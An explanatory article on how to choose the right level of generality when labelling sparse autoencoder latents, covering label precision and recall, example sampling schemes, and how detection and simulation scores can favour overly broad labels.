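# Choosing the right level of generality when labelling a dictionary latent

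## What a label says about a latent, and how it can be too broad or too narrow

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components drawn from a long list. The list is called the dictionary, and the components are called latents. After training, someone has to work out what each latent responds to and describe it in a short phrase, called a label. A labeller could call the same latent "Paris", "French cities" or "anything about France", because all three phrases fit many of the texts it responds to. The phrases differ in how much else they cover, and much of the labeller's work is choosing among them.

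Users of a dictionary depend on that choice because the label is often all they read. Google DeepMind (2025) offers Gemma Scope 2, a public suite of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma language models, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up latents and their labels. Researchers and auditors rely on such labels when they study or steer a model (*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, 2026). If a latent responds to French cities but is labelled "Paris", an auditor who searches for "French cities" may never find it. If it is labelled "anything about France", an auditor will expect it to respond to French wine and grammar too.

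### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. The individual numbers, or neurons, rarely have a single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and gives each feature its own combination of neurons. Each combination amounts to a direction in the space of activations, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

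It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number per latent. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the formula is

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix, b and c are offsets that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from z:

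x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of the directions of the active latents, each weighted by how strongly it is active. Training looks for the values that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the activations of all the latents, so training favours reconstructions that use few of them. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Gao and colleagues themselves prefer a variant called TopK, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. In either design, most latents are at zero most of the time. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical share of active latents below 1 per cent.

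Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. Kim and colleagues give the usual range today as 16,384 to 262,144. Dictionary size affects the choice of label because of feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one.

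A latent fires on a token when its activation is above zero, which is the criterion in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite for sparse autoencoders. This threshold is a convention, and a labeller who cares only about strong activations can set a higher one. A text activates the latent if the latent fires on at least one token in the text.

### How a label comes about

Training doesn't give a latent a label. To find one, a labeller runs the language model over a large body of text, records where the latent fires, selects some of the texts that activate it, and looks for what they have in common. A person can do this for about a hundred latents. For whole dictionaries, researchers use a second language model, called the explainer.

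The research group EleutherAI marks the activating tokens with brackets before it shows the texts to the explainer. In one of its worked examples, the marked words in three snippets are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same snippets in its prompt and gives common idioms in text that conveys positive sentiment as the model answer. The broader label "idioms" fits the snippets just as well. To choose between the two labels, we would need to know whether the latent fires on a gloomy idiom.

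Paulo and colleagues record activations over 10 million tokens and show the explainer 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens for each latent, at a cost of about 200 dollars per million latents. They instruct the explainer to write a short description and not to list possible interpretations. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses ten snippets per latent, along with the latent's layer in the model and its effect on the next-token prediction. Other methods don't use texts when writing the label. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) insert the latent's decoder direction into a language model in place of a word and train that model to describe the direction in words. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also derives labels from the direction.

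Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) observe in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that activating texts show what activates a latent but not what fails to activate it. An explainer given forty snippets about French cities cannot determine from them whether a snippet about French cheese would also activate the latent.

### The label as a classifier

Treating the label as a classifier can give "too broad" an exact meaning. Someone who knows only the label reads a set of texts and predicts whether the latent fires on each one. EleutherAI and Paulo and colleagues both adopt this view. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a similar standard to neuron labels, treating a label as the claim that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. Either the "all" or the "only" part of this claim can fail without the other, and each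 failure has its own measure.

Let F be the set of texts on which the latent fires and C the set of texts that the label covers. Then

label precision = |F ∩ C| / |C|

label recall = |F ∩ C| / |F|

Label precision is the share of texts covered by the label that activate the latent, and it falls when the label is too broad. Label recall is the share of activating texts that the label covers, and it falls when the label is too narrow.

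The standard example is a latent that fires on the word "stop" when "don't" or "won't" comes before it. According to EleutherAI, the label "the word stop" is too broad. It covers every activating text, so its recall is high, but it also covers "bus stop" and "stop the car", so its precision is low. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. Every text it covers activates the latent, but it misses all the cases with "won't". A natural fix would be "stop after a negated auxiliary verb", but that is also too broad if the latent doesn't fire on "can't stop" and "didn't stop". The labeller then has to name the two words, because ordinary language doesn't always have a category of the right size.

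Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, credit Leo Gao with finding the real neuron behind this case and with first noticing that automatic explanations were overly broad. Gao and colleagues describe the neuron as active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and report that an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high score. The score came from a simulation, in which a language model reads the label and predicts the activation at each token, and is scored on how well its predictions correlate with the real values. This kind of score depends much more on recall than on precision, so being too broad lowered the label's score only slightly.

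Suppose a latent fires on 200 of 100,000 snippets, and a labeller is considering three labels, each covering everything the previous one does and more.

| Label | Snippets covered | Of these, activating | Label precision | Label recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 80 | 76 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| "French cities" | 210 | 190 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| "France or French" | 2,000 | 198 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

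The last column is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The label "Paris" is nearly always right where it applies, but it misses 124 of the 200 activating snippets. "France or French" misses only two, but it also covers 1,802 snippets that don't activate the latent.

When one label contains another, a labeller should look at the snippets that only the broader label covers. Widening "Paris" to "French cities" adds 130 snippets, of which 114 activate the latent. Widening it again to "France or French" adds another 1,790, of which eight activate it. Recall never falls when a label widens, so a labeller who considers only recall will always favour broader labels, eventually reaching "any text", which has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.002.

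Accuracy would be a poor way to judge labels here because latents fire so rarely. A label that covers nothing is correct on 99.8 per cent of the invented snippets, while "France or French" is correct on only 98.2 per cent.

Real labels go wrong in the same way. He et al. discuss a latent in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B model whose Neuronpedia label refers to "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". Their own system's label refers to the programming language Dart and its core library. A test text about Dart produced an activation of 135.5, while a text about an HTML button, which also fits the Neuronpedia label, produced zero. One text is not enough to measure the label's precision, but Dart is a small part of programming, and a label that includes all of web development will cover many texts like the one about the button.

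A label can also be too broad because of what it leaves out. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* reports latents whose labels name the right concept but omit the languages and scripts in which the latent tracks it. The labels no longer held when the researchers rendered the same content in Serbian. A label that names a concept without naming a language implicitly covers that concept in every language, so it is too broad for a latent that responds mainly to the English version. Testing on an English corpus would not reveal this. Label precision and recall are always relative to a body of text, so a labeller should know which text was used to measure them.

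### Specificity and sensitivity

Bricken and colleagues use different terms for the same two quantities and reverse the roles, treating the latent as the classifier and the concept as the thing to detect. They call a latent specific if the concept is usually present when the latent fires, and sensitive if the latent usually fires when the concept is present. If the label stands for the concept, their specificity, |F ∩ C| / |F|, is label recall, and their sensitivity, |F ∩ C| / |C|, is label precision.

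Their best-known case is a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fires. The latent therefore has high specificity or, in the other vocabulary, the label "Arabic script" has a recall of 0.81, counted by token. This figure depends heavily on the threshold for firing. Arabic script makes up 25 per cent of the tokens where the latent is barely active and 98 per cent of those where its activation exceeds 5. The latent's sensitivity is not as good, because it does not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent for Arabic script fires instead. Each of these misses lowers the label's precision.

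In this vocabulary, then, a latent whose label is too broad has poor sensitivity. Bricken and colleagues found an example in a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. They had written a program to recognise base64 strings, but its output correlated only weakly with the latent, at 0.38. They attributed this mostly to the program being too broad, because it also accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary had a separate latent. A correlation mixes both kinds of error, so they had to look at the strings to find this out.

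A latent can show poor sensitivity because its label is inaccurate or because the latent fails to fire where it should. Absorption is an example of the second cause, in which a general latent doesn't fire on some members of its category because a more specific latent fires there. Tian and colleagues argue that any test that starts from a written description will struggle to separate the two causes, so their test doesn't use one. A language model reads the activating texts and writes new ones like them, and the sensitivity score is the share of the new texts on which the latent fires. If a latent does well on this test and badly against its label, the problem is more likely to be the label than the latent.

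Other papers use these terms differently. Paulo and colleagues define the sensitivity of an interpretation as how many activating texts it picks out, which is label recall, the opposite of Anthropic's usage. *SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data in which the true features are known and scores each latent as a classifier for its feature, so precision and recall are swapped. In ordinary statistics, the specificity of a label would be the share of texts that don't activate the latent that the label correctly excludes. By that measure, even the very poor label "France or French" scores 98.2 per cent.

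| Share | Label as classifier | Latent as classifier | Low when the label is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the texts on which the latent fires, those that the label covers | Label recall; "sensitivity" in Paulo and colleagues | Precision; "specificity" in Bricken and colleagues | Too narrow |
| Of the texts that the label covers, those on which the latent fires | Label precision | Recall; "sensitivity" in Bricken and colleagues | Too broad |

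### Several meanings, or the wrong one

A low score does not always mean that the label is too broad or too narrow. Kim and colleagues sort failures by whether they come from the label or the latent. The label may leave out a context that the texts share, such as a topic or tone, or a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending. Leaving out a condition makes a label broader, so many of these labels are too broad, as with "stop". In other failures, the latent may fire on texts that have no pattern in common.

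Some latents fall between a clean latent and a jumble because they have two or more separate meanings. Suppose a latent fires on 100 snippets about French cities and 100 knitting patterns. The label "French cities" has a recall of 0.5 because it misses the second meaning. Widening it wouldn't help, since a category that covers both cities and knitting would cover nearly everything. Recall alone doesn't show whether a label is too narrow or lacks a second meaning, but the labeller can tell by reading the activating texts that the label misses. If the label is "Paris" and those texts mention Lyon and Marseille, it should be wider. It needs a second part if they are about something unrelated, such as purl stitches.

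It is not always clear whether a label is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent labelled as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A language model using this label to identify the activating texts was right 74 per cent of the time. With a broader label it was right 93 per cent of the time, but that label combined words for separation, such as "zones" and "cushions", with "buff" and the television series about Buffy. The first label may have been too narrow, or the latent may have two meanings or respond largely to a string of letters.

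Researchers differ on what to do with labels that list several things. The grading instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* give 3 points to a useful but moderately broad explanation and 1 to a list of unrelated items or a label too broad to use. A list is acceptable only if its items describe a single property. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook multiple meanings, and they propose a format with separate components. The first policy suits someone selecting clean latents for further study. The component format is more accurate for someone who has to describe every latent in a dictionary, because a single phrase for a latent with several meanings would either omit one or be too broad.

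A label can also be false. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined latents that looked like detectors of reasoning because they were much more active on worked solutions than on general web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 strongest candidates and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates became measurably more active. The researchers then analysed 248 of those that did not. A language model wrote passages that shared the suspected phrasing but contained no reasoning, and these activated the latents. It also paraphrased real reasoning, and the paraphrases did not activate them. None of the 248 passed as a genuine detector of reasoning. Many responded to openers such as "Let's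 break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

Making the label "reasoning" narrower ("mathematical reasoning") or broader ("thinking") would not fix it, because all three labels describe the wrong property. Some texts contain reasoning without the openers, and others contain the openers without reasoning. Both label precision and label recall fall once the test includes such texts. The false label looked good in the original comparison because reasoning and the openers occurred together there.

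## Gathering the examples from which a label is written

An explainer writes a label from only a few dozen of the texts on which a latent fires. If every one of those texts mentions Paris, "Paris" is the natural label, even if the latent also fires on Lyon and Marseille. The choice of texts therefore largely determines how general the label will be.

The corpus limits which examples are available. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text in 256-token passages. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents, an average of 30 per cent of the latents in each layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15 per cent never fired. With the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoders' training text, those shares fell to 15 and 1 per cent. The sampling scheme hardly matters for a latent that fires no more than 200 times, because the forty strongest examples are at least a fifth of the total.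 It matters more when a latent fires 50,000 times and the forty strongest are less than 0.1 per cent of its examples.

Snippet length also affects how specific a label can be. Paulo and colleagues use 32 tokens and expect to do badly on latents that depend on longer stretches of text. Suppose a latent fires on French cities, but only in legal contracts. If the snippets leave out everything that identifies the text as a contract, the explainer can't name that condition, and the label will be too broad.

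### Strong, weak and silent examples

The simplest scheme keeps only the strongest activations. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes an extreme version that needs no explainer. The researchers ran a language model over 83.5 million tokens of mathematics and labelled each of 131,072 latents with the five different tokens on which it fired most strongly. This takes little compute, and 99 per cent of the latents got a label, but a list of tokens doesn't generalise. Someone who reads "Paris, Lyon, Nice" still has to decide whether the latent responds to French cities, European cities or places in general.

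In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues came to distrust the strongest examples, because many neurons that appear to have a single meaning at high activations have several at lower ones. For their human evaluation, they divided the range between zero and a latent's maximum activation into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled evenly from them. Paulo and colleagues also sample across the range, but they use deciles, each containing a tenth of the activating examples. The two schemes can give quite different samples. If a latent's maximum is 11 and nine tenths of its activations are below 1, sampling by equal-width intervals takes only one example in 11 from below 1, whereas sampling by decile takes nine in ten. Sampling by decile is in effect random sampling with less variation between samples.

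*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a mixture, giving the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. A third of a full set of thirty therefore comes from the very top, but the set also includes examples where the latent is barely active. The test examples come from a separate set of articles, so a label can't score well just by describing the texts the explainer was given.

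All these schemes show the explainer only texts on which the latent fires. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead give a language model ten random activating phrases and ten random non-activating ones, and ask for a label that captures what the activating phrases have in common. A non-activating text can rule out a label that is too broad. If the latent does not fire on a passage about French cheese, "anything about France" is wrong, or at least needs an exception. Only an activating text that falls outside the label can show that the label is too narrow.

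Ten random silent texts will seldom include the cheese, though. In the invented example of the previous section, the latent stays silent on 99,800 snippets, of which 1,802 fit the label "France or French". The chance that ten random silent snippets include at least one of these is about 17 per cent. The other 83 per cent of the time, the explainer gets ten texts on subjects such as football or tax law, which every candidate label would exclude. Hard negatives, which are silent texts that closely resemble the activating ones, are much more useful.

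### Why activating examples leave the level open

Children face the same problem when they learn words. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses the example of a child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog, mammal or animal, and hearing more Dalmatians called feps doesn't rule out any of these meanings, because every Dalmatian is also a dog, a mammal and an animal. But after hearing four Dalmatians called feps, most people would guess that the word means Dalmatian, because if it meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all four were Dalmatians.

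Xu and Tenenbaum call the rule behind this guess the size principle. Let X be a set of n examples and h a hypothesis about the category, with |h| members. If someone draws the examples at random from the category, the probability of drawing any particular member is 1/|h|, and the probability of the whole set is 1/|h|ⁿ. Bayes' rule then gives

P(h | X) ∝ P(h) / |h|ⁿ

for every hypothesis that contains all the examples, and zero for the others. P(h) is the prior, meaning how plausible the hypothesis was before the examples came in. Smaller categories gain on larger ones with every further example that fits both.

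In the invented example, "Paris" covers 80 snippets and "French cities" covers 210. Suppose the explainer initially gives the two labels equal probability and is then shown three random activating snippets, all of which mention Paris. The odds in favour of "Paris" are now (210/80)³, or about 18 to 1. After ten such snippets they would be about 15,500 to 1. A single snippet about Lyon would reduce the probability of "Paris" to zero. If the three snippets are about Paris, Lyon and Nice, the remaining candidates are "French cities" and "France or French", which covers 2,000 snippets, and the odds in favour of the narrower label are (2000/210)³, or about 860 to 1. Random activating snippets alone can therefore count against a label that is too broad, even though they never contradict it.

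The strongest activations are not a random sample, however. Of the 200 snippets that activate the invented latent, 76 mention Paris, so ten chosen at random would all mention Paris only about once in 16,000 tries. But if the latent fires hardest on Paris and more weakly on the other French cities, its ten strongest snippets will all mention Paris. The same would be true if it responded to Paris alone, so these snippets don't change the odds between the two labels. An explainer that treats them as a random sample will be extremely confident in a label that is too narrow.

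Xu and Tenenbaum say that the size principle is only rational to the extent that the examples are a random sample. They also show how much depends on the prior. A learner who gave every possible set of objects the same prior would always choose the set containing only the examples seen, and would never generalise. People avoid this because they favour certain kinds of category, perhaps including ones at a middle level, such as "dog". An explainer must have similar preferences. It will tend to prefer a category with an everyday name, and when the examples don't show which level is right, that preference will determine how general the label is.

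This argument comes from cognitive science, not from experiments on autoencoders. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people follow the principle more often when told explicitly that the examples are a random sample from the category, but that they don't follow it consistently. A language model that reads forty snippets may weigh them differently. The strict formula would also be a poor guide for real latents, which are messier than word meanings. In the invented example, the label "French cities" doesn't fit 10 of the 200 activating snippets. A random sample of forty would include at least one of those ten nearly nine times out of ten, and the formula would then give the best available label a probability of zero. A sensible labeller tolerates a few exceptions. The point about sampling still holds, because no method of inference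 can recover Lyon from a set of examples that was bound to leave it out.

### What happened when researchers compared the schemes

EleutherAI tried several ways of choosing examples on dictionaries for GPT-2 and Llama models: the 10, 20 or 40 strongest examples; 20 or 40 drawn from the strongest 200; 10, 20 or 40 drawn from all activating examples; and an even mixture of examples drawn from the strongest 200 and from all activating examples. Labels written from the strongest examples were narrow and didn't fit the rest of the activation range. Sampling from all activating examples produced labels that fit weak activations better.

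Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemma 2 9B, a dictionary of 131,000 latents and a test set of more than 500 latents. They tested each label on 100 texts that activated the latent, ten from each decile, and 100 that did not. In detection scoring, a language model uses the label to predict which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label. In embedding scoring, a small model ranks the texts by their similarity to the label. The table gives the median scores.

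| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from all activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread over the activation range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The two schemes that cover the whole range score almost the same, as expected if sampling by decile is nearly random sampling. Both score slightly higher on fuzzing and detection than the scheme that uses only the strongest examples. The gap in median detection score is 0.02, while the middle half of the latents spans about 0.2 under every scheme. The strongest examples do better on embedding scores, perhaps because they give shorter and more concrete labels, which work better as search queries.

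The medians don't show a trade-off between precision and recall. Labels written from top examples were better at rejecting texts that don't activate the latent, but their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened, so they are too narrow in the sense of the previous section. Paulo and colleagues point out that they would have missed this loss of recall if they had tested the labels only on strong activations, as researchers often do. But their own test gives every decile equal weight, which suits labels written from the whole range, and EleutherAI had remarked that drawing the labelling and test examples from the same distribution ought to raise scores. The comparison shows how to get a label that covers weak activations, on the assumption that a label should cover them.

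The choice of scheme can raise or lower an individual latent's scores far more than it changes the medians. The narrow "buffer" label in the previous section came from the top examples, and the label that added Buffy came from the whole range. The wider label also scored higher on fuzzing, 0.95 to 0.80. For another latent, the top examples gave the better label. The explainer used them to write a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. When given examples from the whole range, it wrote a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, which scored 0.54 on detection, hardly better than a random label.

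The food latent was on topic through most of its activation range, including many weak activations. The food label scored 0.89 on 200 texts, which means 22 mistakes. Even if all 22 were on activating texts, the label would have identified 78 of the 100 activating texts, which were spread over all ten deciles. However, the explainer produced this label only when given the clearest examples. Weak examples can therefore lead to a bad label even when a good label would cover them, which is a reason to mix in some strong ones.

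The median detection score rose from 0.71 for labels written from ten examples to 0.74 for those written from forty, and was 0.73 for those written from sixty. An ideal learner would keep making its label more precise as it saw more random examples, but this test might not detect the improvement, because a label that is somewhat too broad seldom loses points on random texts where the latent is inactive.

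EleutherAI also gave the explainer more information about each example, such as the strength of the activations and the tokens that the latent makes more likely, and asked it to reason step by step. None of this improved the scores significantly. The explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vague labels, which EleutherAI thought might be due to the limits of the model it used. Paulo and colleagues later got a median detection score of 0.74 with activation strengths in the prompt, 0.73 without them, and 0.73 with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning took much more time and computation, so they left it out of their main experiments.

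Their step-by-step prompt does illustrate how reasoning can change a label's level of generality. In the idioms example from the previous section, the explainer's reasoning first identifies only that the three snippets contain common idioms, then checks for anything missed and adds that all three are positive in tone. If half the idioms in the corpus were in positive texts, and the three snippets were drawn at random from those that activate the latent, this result would be eight times as likely if the latent required a positive tone as it would be if the latent fired on any idiom. If the three were the latent's strongest activations, they would be much weaker evidence, because the latent might fire on all idioms but more strongly on positive ones.

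Random sampling adds chance variation to the scores, which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the phrasing of the label, and compared the effects with those of changing the autoencoder's design. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the design for less than 7 per cent. For detection scores on the larger Apertus-8B, the corpus accounted for half of the variance. Under three of their four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

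These figures describe scores. The labels themselves seemed to change little, since an automatic measure of their similarity stayed high even when scores moved a lot. But that measure may be too coarse to detect a change in generality, because "Paris" and "French cities" are also similar phrases. A labeller can check whether a label's generality depends on which examples were drawn by writing the label twice from separate samples and comparing what the two versions cover.

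### How far down the activation range a label must reach

Labels written from top examples can be narrow, and whether that is a fault depends on which activations they have to describe. The best-documented case is the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues. When the latent's activation exceeds 5, nearly every token is in Arabic script, but when it is barely active, only 25 per cent are. Across 40 million tokens, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the output of a program that detects Arabic script. The correlation is not higher partly because the latent does not fire on some Arabic tokens. For example, when a character takes up two tokens, it usually fires only on the last.

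Of the tokens with the weakest activations, 25 per cent are Arabic, which is nearly 200 times the share of Arabic in the training text. The label "Arabic script" is therefore informative about weak activations too, although it is a bad description of most of them. A labeller who saw only the weakest activations might give up on the label.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand activating examples fitted that description, and those with strong activations all fitted it very well. Weaker activations also occur on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. These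 weaker activations are not random, because their subjects resemble the bridge in some way. The label "landmarks" therefore comes closer to fitting the whole range of activations than "the Golden Gate Bridge", which fits the strongest ones.

One way to settle the matter is to weight each text by how strongly the latent fires on it. If a(t) is the activation on text t, and F and C are again the texts on which the latent fires and those that the label covers, then

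weighted label recall = Σ a(t) over F ∩ C / Σ a(t) over F

Suppose the bridge latent fires on 100 snippets about the bridge, with an average activation of 8, and on 300 snippets about other landmarks, with an average of 0.5. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" has an ordinary recall of only 0.25, but its recall weighted by activation is 800/950, or 0.84.

Bricken and colleagues favour this kind of weighting because strong activations affect the model's output more, so interpreting them correctly matters most. In the one-layer model they studied, a latent's effect on the scores for the next token is roughly proportional to its activation. They consider the argument plausible but not conclusive for larger models. When they plotted the Arabic latent's activations weighted by strength, most of the total came from Arabic text.

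Weak activations may also be partly an accident of training. Bricken and colleagues found that they generally fitted the interpretation less well, and suggest that a latent's direction may differ slightly from that of the feature it should match, so that other features overlapping with it produce small activations. They also trained a dictionary on a second language model that differed only in its random starting point, and found an Arabic latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic latent. The second latent was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1. If only the content of the weak range varies between training runs, a label that describes that range in detail describes something incidental.

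A labeller can't know whether a latent's weak activations are incidental without reading some of them. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for DNA sequences whose weak activations often disagreed with a program that recognised strings of the letters A, T, C and G. They read examples of the disagreements and found that the latent was right in all but two. For instance, it had fired on sequences with spaces between the letters and on the notation that introduces a sequence. Discarding the weak activations would have made the latent look narrower than it was. Discarding them also hides any second meaning that appears only at low activations.

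Weak activations are also numerous, since nine tenths of the activating texts lie below the top decile by definition, and some users count every one. Jiang and colleagues compare collections of text by the share of documents in which each latent fires, whatever the strength. The bridge latent could fire in a large share of guidebooks to Rome and Cairo, and a reader who had only the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would wrongly conclude that many of them mention the bridge. Their labelling method suits this use because it draws the activating phrases at random.

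The labeller should therefore decide which activations to cover based on how the label will be used, then sample examples from them at random. If a user will act only when the Arabic latent exceeds 5, the label needs to fit the activations above 5, and the labeller can ignore the confusing ones below that. Showing the explainer only the forty strongest examples would still be a mistake, because they may all be of one kind, such as news reports in Arabic, and the label would then leave out Persian and Urdu.

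## Testing whether a label is too broad

If a latent fires on French cities, the label "France or French" is too broad, and a test should expose the mistake. In the usual tests, a second language model, the scorer, uses the label to predict what the latent does on texts that the explainer hasn't seen. Labels that are too broad often pass these tests, mainly because of the texts researchers use.

### How the usual scores work

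Simulation scoring is the token-by-token test on which the label "the word stop" did very well. Bills and colleagues introduced it for neurons. The score is the correlation between the scorer's predictions and the real activations, which is 1 for a perfect label and about 0 for a useless one.

Gao and colleagues object that this score depends mostly on recall. Suppose the test texts contain 1,000 tokens, and the "stop" neuron fires on ten of them. A scorer given the label "the word stop" marks those ten and two other occurrences of the word. If we count activations only as on or off, the correlation is 0.91. But if only one "stop" in ten activates the neuron in ordinary text, the same label would have a correlation of about 0.32 over a large sample of such text.

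When the latent and the label both apply to few tokens, the correlation is close to √(label precision × label recall), so precision affects it. But this precision is measured only on the test texts, and a test made up largely of activating texts will contain few tokens that fit the label without activating the latent.

Detection scoring asks only for a yes or no on each whole text. EleutherAI drew 50 activating texts for each latent, five from each tenth of the activation range, added 20 random silent texts, and showed the scorer a random mix of five at a time. The result is a balanced accuracy:

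balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of silent texts rejected)

A scorer that guesses gets 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues use a related measure, the probability that the scorer ranks an activating text above a non-activating one, and they also choose the non-activating texts at random. Detection is popular because it is cheap. For five test texts, EleutherAI's detection prompts used under 800 tokens, while its simulation prompts used about 24,000. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million latents with the small model GPT-4o mini would have cost $125 by detection and $4,700 by simulation.

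Comparing scores on fuzzing, the variant with marked tokens, and detection can help to find one kind of broad label. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label that names the right tokens but not their contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. For example, if a latent fires on "the" only in legal contracts, the label "the word the" picks out the right tokens but also fits nearly every text where the latent doesn't fire. With a rarer word such as "stop", few random texts where the latent doesn't fire contain the word, so the detection score stays high even if the label is too broad.

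A gap between the two scores is only a hint, however. In EleutherAI's tests, the scorer almost never recognised wrongly marked examples, even though the wrong tokens were random. Van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the labels and measured how far the scores still reflected stable differences between latents, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The results for the two models were 0.82 and 0.93 with detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 with fuzzing. Fuzzing scores therefore depend too heavily on a label's wording to show much about its meaning.

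### What random silent texts miss

The French-cities latent in the invented example fires on 200 of 100,000 snippets. Detection scoring gives the wrong label the higher score when it uses random texts on which the latent doesn't fire. The table assumes a scorer that applies each label without error.

| Label | Activating texts accepted | Random silent texts rejected | Balanced accuracy | Silent texts about France rejected | Balanced accuracy |
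|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French cities" | 0.950 | 0.9998 | 0.975 | 0.989 | 0.969 |
| "France or French" | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0 | 0.495 |

When the silent snippets are chosen at random, "France or French" scores 0.986 and "French cities" scores 0.975. The broad label wrongly matches 1,802 silent snippets, but that is a small share of the 99,800 tested, so these errors lower its score less than missing ten activating snippets lowers the score of "French cities". When the test uses only silent snippets about France, the broad label matches all 1,802 of them and its score falls to 0.495, slightly worse than guessing. "French cities" matches 20 of them and scores 0.969.

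Small tests make the problem worse. A set of 20 random silent snippets, as in EleutherAI's test, would contain nothing about France 69 per cent of the time. With 100 snippets, as in the test of Paulo and colleagues, this would still happen 16 per cent of the time.

A labeller can recover label precision from a test with random silent texts by correcting for how rarely the latent fires. Let p be the share of all texts on which the latent fires, r the label recall, and f the share of silent texts that the label covers. Then

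label precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

For "France or French", p is 0.002, r is 0.99 and f is 0.018, which gives the true precision of 0.10. Measuring f well enough is difficult. A label with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of only 0.5 would cover about one silent snippet in 525, so a labeller would have to score several hundred random snippets to expect one mistake. For a latent that fires a tenth as often, a label with the same recall and precision would cover fewer than one silent snippet in 5,000. Gao and colleagues therefore expect overly broad labels to become a more serious problem as dictionaries grow and latents become sparser and more specific.

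Gao and colleagues say that measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator is extremely compute-intensive, so they used labels that a program can apply. Their method, an improved version of Neuron to Graph, takes texts that activate a latent and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces individual tokens with padding to find out which positions matter, and turns the others into wildcards. This produces patterns such as "don't stop", which a program can search for in a large corpus with very little compute. For one latent the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and for another, 0.06 and 0.05. These patterns suit latents that respond to fixed phrases, but they can express "French cities" only as a list. Gao and colleagues still wanted a way to approximate precision for labels in ordinary English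 without using so much compute.

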